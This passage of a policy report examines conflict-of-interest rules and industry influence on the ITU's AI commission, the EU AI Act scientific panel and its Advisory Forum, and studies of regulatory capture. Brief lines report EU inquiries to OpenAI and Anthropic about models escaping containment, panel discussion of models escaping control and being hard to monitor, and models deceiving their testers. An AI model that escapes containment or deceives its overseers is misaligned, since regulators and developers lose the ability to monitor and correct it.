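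The signatories called industry and governments "indispensable" and did not want companies removed. They asked for seats on the commission, a regular channel for civil society's expertise, and an explanation of how the commission relates to the Scientific Panel and the UN's intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They did not ask for declarations of interests or a decision rule. A few extra seats would add dissenting voices, but campaigners could still be outvoted under rules that are not public.

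Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who sits on the UN's Scientific Panel, also signed, publicly criticising the makeup of another UN body. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, she contrasts civil society's presence at the Geneva events with its exclusion from the commission.

The ITU doesn't appear to have published a reply, but the commission's web page has changed. One version lists civil society among the groups the commission brings together. In the version that mentions new commissioners, the ITU leaves out civil society and promises a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives". Neither version is dated, so the letter may not have prompted the change. If the second version is the later one, the ITU has corrected the description but not yet the membership.

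Other critics object to the whole approach. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives" and expected scepticism from a public that already dislikes politicians' closeness to the industry. Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, argued in Tech Policy Press that the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable since 2019 and relied on private investment to achieve it. In his view, spreading AI quickly is a different goal from reducing the power of the largest firms, and the UN keeps pursuing rapid spread while warning about those firms' power.

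McNeil doesn't mention the commission, but it fits his description well. Kagame could reasonably answer that Rwanda has few ways to get computing power soon without companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. That is a decent reason to make deals with them, but less clearly a reason to give them most of the seats on a UN commission, since governments can negotiate with a supplier without asking it to help set the agenda.

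### What the commission had produced by December 2026

The commission held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, during the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. Members "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions", according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The ITU named no document, target or sum of money. In the same week, another ITU-backed group, which was finishing its work on the resilience of submarine cables, adopted a final report with recommendations.

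Kagame told the meeting that members should go beyond having a conversation and turn whatever they agreed into "tangible and practical outcomes", according to his website. The commission has promised calls to action that pair each statement of priorities with concrete initiatives, but none appears to be public as of early December. Since members meet only once a year, at the summit, the first may not come until mid-2027.

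In September, Benioff told AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued, as Herrera (2026) put it in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*. He was speaking as the head of Salesforce, and he may also favour new laws. But he is one of the two people leading the "AI Trust" work, which is supposed to examine where intervention should come from, and he has publicly urged companies to start with themselves.

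In June, Guterres called on every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land footprints and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030, Common Dreams reports. The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft and a senior Google executive sit on the commission. The members could show that they are willing to make demands of their own companies by issuing a call to action that commits those three to his proposal. Outsiders could then check whether the companies kept to it.

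## The EU's scientific panel, which excludes employees of AI providers

No employee of an AI provider may sit on the scientific panel that the EU created under its AI Act, whereas people from business hold most of the seats on the ITU's commission. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities can also ask them for help.

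### Why enforcement calls for stricter rules

Unlike the UN's Scientific Panel, whose reports governments can ignore, the EU panel can trigger an investigation. If a simple majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

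If a third of the panel agrees, the member leading a task can also ask the Commission to demand unpublished information from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse the request. Only that member and the colleagues working on the task can see the answer.

In autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

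A Google employee on the panel would have helped question two competitors and might have gained access to their trade secrets. That would be a problem even if the employee were fair. A company can also challenge an enforcement decision in court, and a conflict of interest among the experts behind the decision would give its lawyers an argument against it. The panel only advises, so the Commission could in theory correct for a biased expert, but it set up the panel because it needed expertise its own officials lacked.

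### Article 10, clause by clause

Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the independence rules. Under its first paragraph, experts serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work. They can't send a temporary replacement, unlike OECD experts, who can do so when they have a conflict. The AI Act also bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

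The second paragraph bars experts, during their two-year term, from being employees of a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or from having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". It isn't clear whether that condition also limits the ban on employment. It probably limits only the ban on contracts, because the preamble calls for independence from "any provider". Without the condition, the ban on contracts would cover anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since they have a contract with OpenAI.

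The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) repeats the ban without that limit. Read literally, it would exclude a ChatGPT subscriber, which officials can't have meant. The regulation is the binding text, but someone with a small consulting contract may have read the call and decided not to apply.

"Provider" is also a broad term. Under the AI Act it includes public bodies, and companies or institutions that release a system under their own name for free. A university that offers the public a chatbot could therefore be a provider, which would make all its professors employees of a provider. The panel is made up mostly of academics, so the Commission presumably doesn't read the rule that way.

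The third paragraph requires applicants to declare, with their application, any interests that may compromise their independence or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so, including the circumstances of close family. By contrast, governments removed "perceived" conflicts from the UN's disclosure rule during the negotiations. The fourth paragraph requires experts to update the declaration before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change.

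Under the fifth, the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures" against an expert who breaks these rules, including dismissal. It therefore does not have to dismiss a member, even one who takes a job at an AI company. The Commission can fill an empty seat from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

Other articles specify who reads the declarations and what a member with a conflict may still do, both of which the UN left open. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run together, must identify and manage conflicts. The Commission must consider them when it assigns tasks, and it can exclude a member from meetings, drafting, discussions or votes. It must also publish the declarations.

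These rules protect the panel from companies much better than from the Commission, which appoints the members, assigns their tasks and provides their secretariat. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure, but members can issue an alert on their own initiative.

### A company scientist, a funded professor and a former employee

A scientist at Google DeepMind can't join the panel. The regulation bans employment by an AI provider only during the term, but the call for applications also banned it at the time of application, so the scientist would have had to resign before knowing whether they would be selected. Unpaid leave wouldn't help, because someone on leave is still an employee. But a scientist at an investment fund that owns a tenth of an AI company could apply, because the fund isn't a provider.

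The rules are less clear about a professor with a research grant from an AI company. The company often signs the grant agreement with the university, so the professor may have no contract with a provider. If the professor did sign it, the regulation's test is whether the agreement could affect their independence, and a grant that pays for half a laboratory surely could. The call would exclude a professor who signed, whatever the size of the grant.

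Yet the form attached to the same call leaves it to officials to weigh research money. Applicants state on it whether they or their research organisation have received any support in the past five years. According to the guidance, answering yes "does not automatically disqualify" anyone. Officials could appoint the professor without restrictions, appoint them but keep them out of work on the company's models, or reject them. The European Commission doesn't explain how large or recent a grant has to be to lead to any of these results.

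A former employee who still holds shares in the company isn't barred either. The rules have no cooling-off period, so someone could apply the day after leaving a provider. Owning shares isn't usually a contract with the company, though an agreement under which the company still owes a former employee stock probably is. Applicants state on the form whether they have current holdings above €10,000, or 5% of the votes, in any one company. Someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could answer no, although a final question covers anything else that might seem to undermine their independence.

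Nobody has to sell their shares in an AI provider to join the panel. A former employee with €2 million in company stock could apply, while a junior engineer at the same company with no stock could not, even though the former employee would have far more to lose if the company were fined. Officials could reject the former employee or make them abstain, but the regulation leaves that to their judgement.

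The AI Office has been clearer about the independence of the outside evaluators who test the riskiest models. They should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a July 2026 workshop. Applying the same standard to panel members would make it much easier to decide how to treat grants and shares.

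### The Irish warning about funded academics

In September 2024, before the Commission had written these rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned it that AI companies also reach regulators through the academics and think tanks they fund. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), urged officials to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. The letter also cited a March 2024 judgment in favor of D&A Pharma, a drug company that had challenged an EU decision over a lack of impartiality. ICCL argued that AI companies would bring similar challenges if the panel gave them grounds to.

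The final rules partly address this warning. Professors have to disclose company money even if it went to their university, and the public can read their answers. The Commission's 2018 form for its expert group included much the same question, but officials later refused to release the answers. On the main point, though, the Commission chose to manage conflicts of interest. The AI Act gave it some basis for this choice by directing the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" them.

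Eliminating every conflict would be difficult if it meant excluding anyone whose university takes money from an AI company, because that could rule out whole computer science departments with no connection to the funding. Banning only members whose own research group takes such money would be easier. ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, since the EU and its member governments fund many of the best academics, and it suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Act's Advisory Forum instead.

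The legal risk is greatest when an expert with a conflict of interest leads a task. The Commission may appoint one lead author and two contributors for each task, so one person with a stake in the outcome could write much of the advice that the AI Office relies on. Officials will remove most of this risk if they use the declarations of interest properly when choosing those three. Otherwise, a court might still overturn a decision based on the advice, even though the panel has 57 other members.

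### The 60 members and their declarations

Most members work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society, according to the European Commission. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, is also a member.

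The rules allow former employees of AI providers to serve, and panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Such work may count as a contract that could affect a member's independence, depending on who signed it, what it pays and how the Commission interprets Article 10.

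The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations of interests in one file, linked from its list of members. The UN's panel has published nothing similar. Publication doesn't prove the declarations are complete or that officials acted on them. There seems to have been no public dispute over any member's declaration.

In June 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as a special envoy to advise on industrial uses of AI, and critics objected to the conflict of interest, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. Four civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in the EU, according to the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). Siemens sells AI for factories,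 so Snabe's post there would very probably have kept him off the panel, but Article 10 doesn't apply to special envoys. On 18 November he presented his plans to the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The Advisory Forum, where companies have seats

AI companies can join the Advisory Forum, which the European Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. The Commission says it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small firms and larger ones, but doesn't specify numbers (Springlex, *Article 67 Advisory forum*, 2024).

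| | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individuals | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, plus five permanent EU agencies and standards bodies |
| Employees of AI providers | Excluded | Allowed |
| Main subject | General-purpose models | The whole AI Act, including technical standards |
| Can act unasked | Yes, by issuing alerts | Its opinions are at the request of the Commission or the AI Board |
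| Leadership | Chair and vice-chair, whom members recommend and the Commission appoints | Two elected co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views |

The Forum's members elected their co-chairs on 16 November 2026. Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, represents commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology represents non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

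The Forum has some influence of its own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult it when requesting new technical standards. Standards matter a lot to companies because they turn the Act's general duties into specific tests.

Campaigners doubt that the Forum is balanced. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and asked whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". The count is only a rough guide to the Forum's balance, because trade associations can also register as non-profits, which would make civil society's share smaller, and university members may add to the non-commercial side.

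The Forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) complained that the AI Office still had no clear timeline for it seven months later. Members therefore missed the chance to comment collectively on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI. The delay also affected companies, but the largest could still make their views heard through their lobbyists in Brussels.

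### What exclusion costs in expertise

Few people seem to have argued publicly for giving companies seats on the EU panel, perhaps because companies have seats on the Forum. The closest argument is about how strictly to treat ties weaker than employment. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament aide who worked on the AI Act, wants the panel to include people who have tested frontier models from outside the companies. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, points out that the best experts often have industry research grants or contracts to probe companies' models for weaknesses. He thinks this is acceptable if enough other members have no such ties and the panel is "impartial as a group".

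Zenner is right that a ban on every tie would exclude many of the people who know these models best. But the panel's impartiality as a group helps mainly when all 60 members vote, and does little when three of them carry out a task. Officials would still have to keep members with conflicts of interest off particular tasks.

Zenner was at least as worried about national quotas. At least 48 of the 60 experts must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these countries should have at least one if it has a suitable candidate. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would all have an expert ready for the job. The Commission appointed 11 members from other countries, including two Americans, out of a maximum of 12. The quotas may well have kept more expertise off the panel than the ban on company employees did.

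The ban deprives the panel of some current know-how, because a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly. The panel can make up for some of this by holding hearings with companies, provided it publishes who took part and what it concluded. It can also use its power to seek developers' unpublished data. Both routes are slower than asking a fellow panel member, and they depend on members knowing what to ask for.

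Excluding employees of AI providers probably weakens the panel most on the subjects it discussed at a special meeting in October 2026: models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. Much of the work on these subjects happens inside a few companies. The panel was still defining its first tasks in late November, so it is too early to tell whether the exclusion makes its advice worse.

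## Is there evidence that company members changed the conclusions?

No public document shows that a company member changed a conclusion of any UN or intergovernmental AI advisory body since 2023. These bodies publish their finished reports but very little about how members agreed on them, so few documents could show such a change. The best evidence comes from an earlier body, the EU's 2018 expert group. One of its members later told a reporter that industry colleagues had threatened to walk out over one word.

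### What would count as evidence

The most convincing proof would be a draft with a strong sentence, a company member's written objection to it, and a later draft with a weaker sentence. Each of these records is much less useful alone. Two drafts show that the text changed but not who changed it. A comment log shows who asked for a change, and minutes show whether anyone else wanted it too. A company member's dissent would suggest that the others had resisted that member's view. Former members can fill some gaps from memory, though they may hold grudges. Researchers could also compare bodies that have company members with similar ones that don't.

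| Body | Versions to compare | Comments or minutes | Recorded dissent | Members' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body | Interim and final reports | None public | None | General remarks to the press |
| OECD expert groups | No earlier drafts public | Some summaries, which name speakers only with their consent | Staff may describe it without names | Little beyond announcements |
| GPAI, before the merger | No earlier drafts public | None public | None public, but outputs named the experts who approved them | None about company colleagues |
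| Safety Report | Three editions | Collected but not published | Two notes from Ireland's nominee | The Chair's notes |
| Scientific Panel | Drafts of its founding resolution, but not of its report | None public | None | None about company colleagues |
| ITU commission | No call to action yet | None public | None | Speeches and press statements |
| EU's AI Act panel | No substantial advice yet | Short meeting notices | None | None needed on this point, as it has no company members |

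The Safety Report's organisers probably have the best records. Since the secretariat collates the Expert Advisory Panel's comments under the UK government's procedures, there should be a file showing what Sony's Hiroaki Kitano asked for and what the writers did about it. Publishing that file would largely settle the question for one company member.

Lobbying from outside these bodies is easier to trace than influence from inside. ICC set out its proposed edits to the Scientific Panel's founding resolution clause by clause, and the UN General Assembly's successive drafts are public, so anyone can compare them, although a match is only weak evidence that ICC caused a change. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the panel's own report because they have neither its drafts nor the requests for changes.

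### Why seat counts and agreeable conclusions prove little

Company members have an opportunity to influence a text, but the number of seats they hold doesn't show whether they did. The Advisory Body's five company members could have swayed the other 34 if those members deferred to them on technical matters. They could also have had very little influence if they disagreed with each other, as employees of OpenAI and Hugging Face might well do about openly shared models.

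Conclusions that please companies are also weak evidence that company members changed them, because other people often want the same thing. For example, many governments also wanted the Advisory Body to decide against recommending an agency with enforcement powers, as it did.

The same caution applies to conclusions that companies would dislike. Kaye read the Advisory Body's interim report as a call for regulation in the public interest instead of self-regulation. Google could easily tolerate such a call because the UN cannot regulate companies.

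Industry's reaction is slightly better evidence. In February 2025, the technology trade association CCIA told the UN that the Advisory Body was "a useful blueprint" for the Scientific Panel, but that the new panel needed a broader membership, including experts with "pro-innovation" views on governance (CCIA, 2025). If company members had steered the Advisory Body, CCIA might have been happier with its makeup. But this shouldn't count for much, because trade associations nearly always ask for more.

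The bodies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show whether company members changed the conclusions. In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in the same week the Advisory Body was promoting its final report. McNeil points out in Tech Policy Press that the Advisory Body's warnings about concentrated corporate power were largely absent from the compact. So a text that governments negotiated among themselves was softer on companies than one that five company employees had helped to write. But companies may have lobbied those governments, and diplomats generally write more blandly than experts.

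The Safety Report allows a rough before-and-after comparison, since no companies reviewed the interim version and fourteen reviewed the next. But 19 civil society groups also joined as reviewers, and the writers had eight more months of research. A cleaner comparison may come from a UN panel with company members and an EU panel without them, which are both now looking at AI agents that escape human control. If both publish on the same incident, readers could check whether the UN panel is more lenient toward the developer.

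### Two studies of capture

Research on how AI companies influence policy has mostly studied settings other than UN and intergovernmental advisory bodies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about the United States in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They didn't approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI.

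Under their definition, regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. A good policy that companies lobbied for doesn't count. This test is hard to apply because it depends on what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts interviewed gave 14 different goals.

The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

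| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and access to computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting what outsiders learn |
| Status | 7 | Deference to technical experts and famous executives |
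| Media capture | 7 | Influence over news coverage |

Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They usually feared weak regulation or none. The older theory that big firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors came up in only three interviews.

These numbers show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample wasn't random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues also warn that capture may look very different in international institutions. The interviews took place nearly three years ago, before any body covered here except GPAI and the OECD had published a final report.

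A footnote in the paper lists an expert from an EU think tank among the sources for the idea that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable capture. The paper also lists appointed advisory boards as possible safeguards against capture. Both can be right, because an outside board can check a regulator that is too close to industry, as long as the board isn't filled with industry members.

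In a more recent and broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the tactics of companies and governments into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and breaking or stretching existing laws.

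Two team members labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so the totals depend heavily on those discussions.

The choice of articles matters even more. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing capture, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the EU's negotiations on its AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

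Service on an advisory body is not one of the 27 mechanisms. The closest is "direct involvement in rule-making", but that covers only people who help to write law or policy without a clear legal mandate. A Microsoft researcher on the Scientific Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, and the panel doesn't make rules. A company member could still be involved in other mechanisms on the list, such as playing down risks, but the study gives no reason to think this happens more or less often on an advisory body than elsewhere.

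### The capture argument

Critics rarely spell out the whole argument that company members soften a body's conclusions. It has four steps:

1. Company members have a stake in what the body concludes.
2. That stake affects their judgement, even if they try to be fair.
3. A body that seeks consensus gives each member a brake.
4. Its conclusions therefore come out milder towards companies than they would have otherwise.

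Company members have a stake in the conclusions. The size of that stake is unknown for the UN bodies because they don't publish members' shareholdings, and strict rules may help a company or hurt it.

It is harder to show that a stake affects a particular person's judgement. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, described a hearing where former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that served the company. Those witnesses were speaking for their employer, which company members on the UN panels are not allowed to do.

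But the staffer also noted that companies can support people who already agree with them, so nobody has to change their mind. The personal-capacity rule does not prevent this, because a scientist who sincerely thinks that licences are a bad idea can follow the rule and still say what the employer would have wanted. Fear may also play a part. Oweke mentions that some of the US technology firms with employees on the Scientific Panel have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. An employee who has seen that happen might hesitate to draft a harsh chapter.

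The claim that consensus lets each member hold back a conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. Five members couldn't have blocked the Advisory Body's report, which the United Nations published as a "majority consensus". Staff write the text at the OECD, and the Safety Report's Chair can overrule anyone. GPAI gave a veto to each expert leading a project, but it lost control of its reports in the 2024 merger. Nobody outside the Scientific Panel knows how its members settle disagreements.

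Voting rules don't always prevent a single member from blocking a text. The EU panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but those rules must cover voting "including through silence procedure", according to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). Under that procedure, one objection can be enough. The panel has no company employees who could raise one.

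Members can also slow a text without any formal power. If the only member who has trained a frontier model calls a proposal unworkable, the others may drop it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry figures who oppose regulation like to claim that only "the builders" really understand AI. Threatening to resign can also work, especially if a body needs famous names to be taken seriously. The Advisory Body would have been badly embarrassed if its Google co-chair had resigned, and all its members presumably knew that.

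Committees can reach milder conclusions without any influence from companies. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and governments approve that panel's summaries. A mild report therefore shows that people compromised, but not whether they did so with companies.

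The argument is a good reason to require declarations and recusal, which a body can justify as precautions without proving that anyone has misbehaved. But it is unproven as an account of what has already happened, and its third step is false for several of the bodies.

### The expertise argument

The case for company members also has several steps. Companies know things about advanced AI that others don't, advisory bodies need that knowledge, and company employees can provide it, so company employees should be members. People tend to skip the last step, from providing knowledge to being a member.

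Companies clearly have relevant knowledge, at least about building and testing the largest models. Someone who has tried to prevent models from deceiving their testers could improve a chapter on that problem, but teachers and education researchers would be more useful for a chapter on AI in schools.

Company employees can contribute know-how to an advisory body, but they rarely give it unpublished results. Pouget and colleagues mention requiring companies to report such results, or offering legal protection to companies that do so honestly, with national AI safety institutes as possible go-betweens.

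A body can get even know-how without company members, by holding hearings, asking companies to review drafts or including former employees, as the EU panel does. The remaining argument for full membership is that a member has to defend a claim for months, perhaps in front of a scientist from a rival company who knows when it's wrong, whereas a reviewer only sends in a comment. That seems a real advantage, though repeated hearings with rival companies would provide much of it.

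Supporters of company seats lack evidence, as do their critics. No public record shows a company member correcting a mistake that the others would have missed. This has probably happened many times, since company members are capable and the subject is difficult. But anyone who accepts that without meeting minutes should also accept that a company member has probably persuaded colleagues to remove a sentence or two.

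CCIA makes a different argument when it requests "pro-innovation" experts. It is asking the UN to pick people for their views on regulation, which have little to do with knowing how models work. A panel can reasonably include those views, but a university economist could supply them. Even the campaign group ECNL (2025), in its own submission that month, accepted "independent experts nominated by private sector" as one group on the Scientific Panel, as long as no group dominated its decisions. An expert whom companies nominate but don't employ might be more independent than an employee, but would know less about what goes on inside a lab.

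### Shared members, company evidence and the choice of topics

Companies can also affect a body's conclusions in ways that don't depend on how its company members behave in meetings.

Some people serve on several bodies. United Nations records list James Manyika of Google as co-chair of the Advisory Body, and he has since joined the ITU's commission and informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Kitano sat on the Advisory Body and the Safety Report's panel at the same time. Someone who works with two groups can bring the same argument to both. If the groups' reports then agree, governments may assume that two separate sets of experts reached the same view.

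People from outside companies also have overlapping roles. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel and sits on the EU's panel, so he has more say over more texts than Manyika ever had. Abeba Birhane, who led the 2026 study of capture, is a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, according to OECD's *Abeba Birhane*. Bengio and colleagues list Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer as having helped to write the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. The two had earlier co-written the Carnegie Endowment paper that urged governments to keep such a report going. The field is small, and organisers keep inviting people they know. When two of these bodies agree, comparing their lists of names can help show whether the second report independently confirms the first.

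Dependence on company evidence probably matters more than company membership. The Scientific Panel's job is to summarise existing research, and Oweke points out that industry pays for a lot of that research, which tilts it towards commercial uses of AI and away from AI's effects on society. A panel of 40 professors with no commercial ties would have the same gaps in its evidence. Companies also decide what to reveal about their models. One of Wei's interviewees cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than about earlier models. The United Nations report's references range from peer-reviewed trials to a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

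This route can be measured, unlike most of the others. The Safety Report marks sources that have industry ties with an asterisk, so a researcher could count how many of its main claims rest on them, though nobody seems to have done so. Doing the same count for the Scientific Panel would show whether a report that company employees helped write relies more on company evidence than one they could only comment on.

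The choice of topics is the channel that Wei's experts named most often, but it is also the hardest to study, because a subject that members never discuss leaves no draft. A company member has the clearest opening to influence topics at the OECD, where IBM's Francesca Rossi helps propose them for the AI Futures group as one of its co-chairs. The Chair decides the scope of the Safety Report. The two advisers who worked with him during the planning of the 2026 edition came from his own institute, Mila, and from the KIRA Center, so industry had no obvious part in setting the scope.

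The Scientific Panel's members wrote that they had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but didn't explain how they chose them. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel dwelt on the failings of AI governance instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. It isn't obvious that companies gained anything from this emphasis. It might help a company that wants the Act repealed, but finding gaps in the rules also supports the case for more rules.

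### What former members have said

There are no detailed first-hand accounts of how company members behaved on any body set up since 2023. The closest evidence is what members of the Advisory Body said while still serving. Manyika and Kitano vouched for the group's independence, but both are company executives, so this was to be expected.

Marietje Schaake is a more interesting witness because she often warns about leaving AI governance to private companies. She also sat on the Advisory Body's Executive Committee, so she presumably saw more of Manyika's work as co-chair than most members did. In an interview with Project Syndicate, Schaake (2024) described the rivalry between the United States and China, the divide between democracies and autocracies, and the different priorities of rich and developing countries. She didn't mention any conflict with company members, but the interviewer had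 asked about disagreements among policymakers and between economies, and the Advisory Body still had six months of work left.

Two other members have since published sharp criticism of industry's role in AI policy. One is Birhane, whose appointment was announced in Trinity College Dublin's *Appointment to UN AI Advisory Body*. Her study describes capture as something policymakers should treat as an emergency, but it relies on news reports, not on her own time at the UN. The other, Virginia Dignum, co-wrote the critique of the Scientific Panel's independence. Neither text accuses a former colleague of wrongdoing.

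If a company member had threatened to walk out or openly pushed Google's line, at least one of these three would probably have mentioned it. Their silence is some evidence against crude pressure, but hardly any against subtler kinds, such as when nobody makes a proposal because everyone expects the co-chair to object. They may also have stayed silent because they promised confidentiality or prefer to be polite about people they worked with.

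More evidence may emerge. The story about the EU group's disputed word appeared in 2022, four years after that group started work, and the Advisory Body first met only three years ago.
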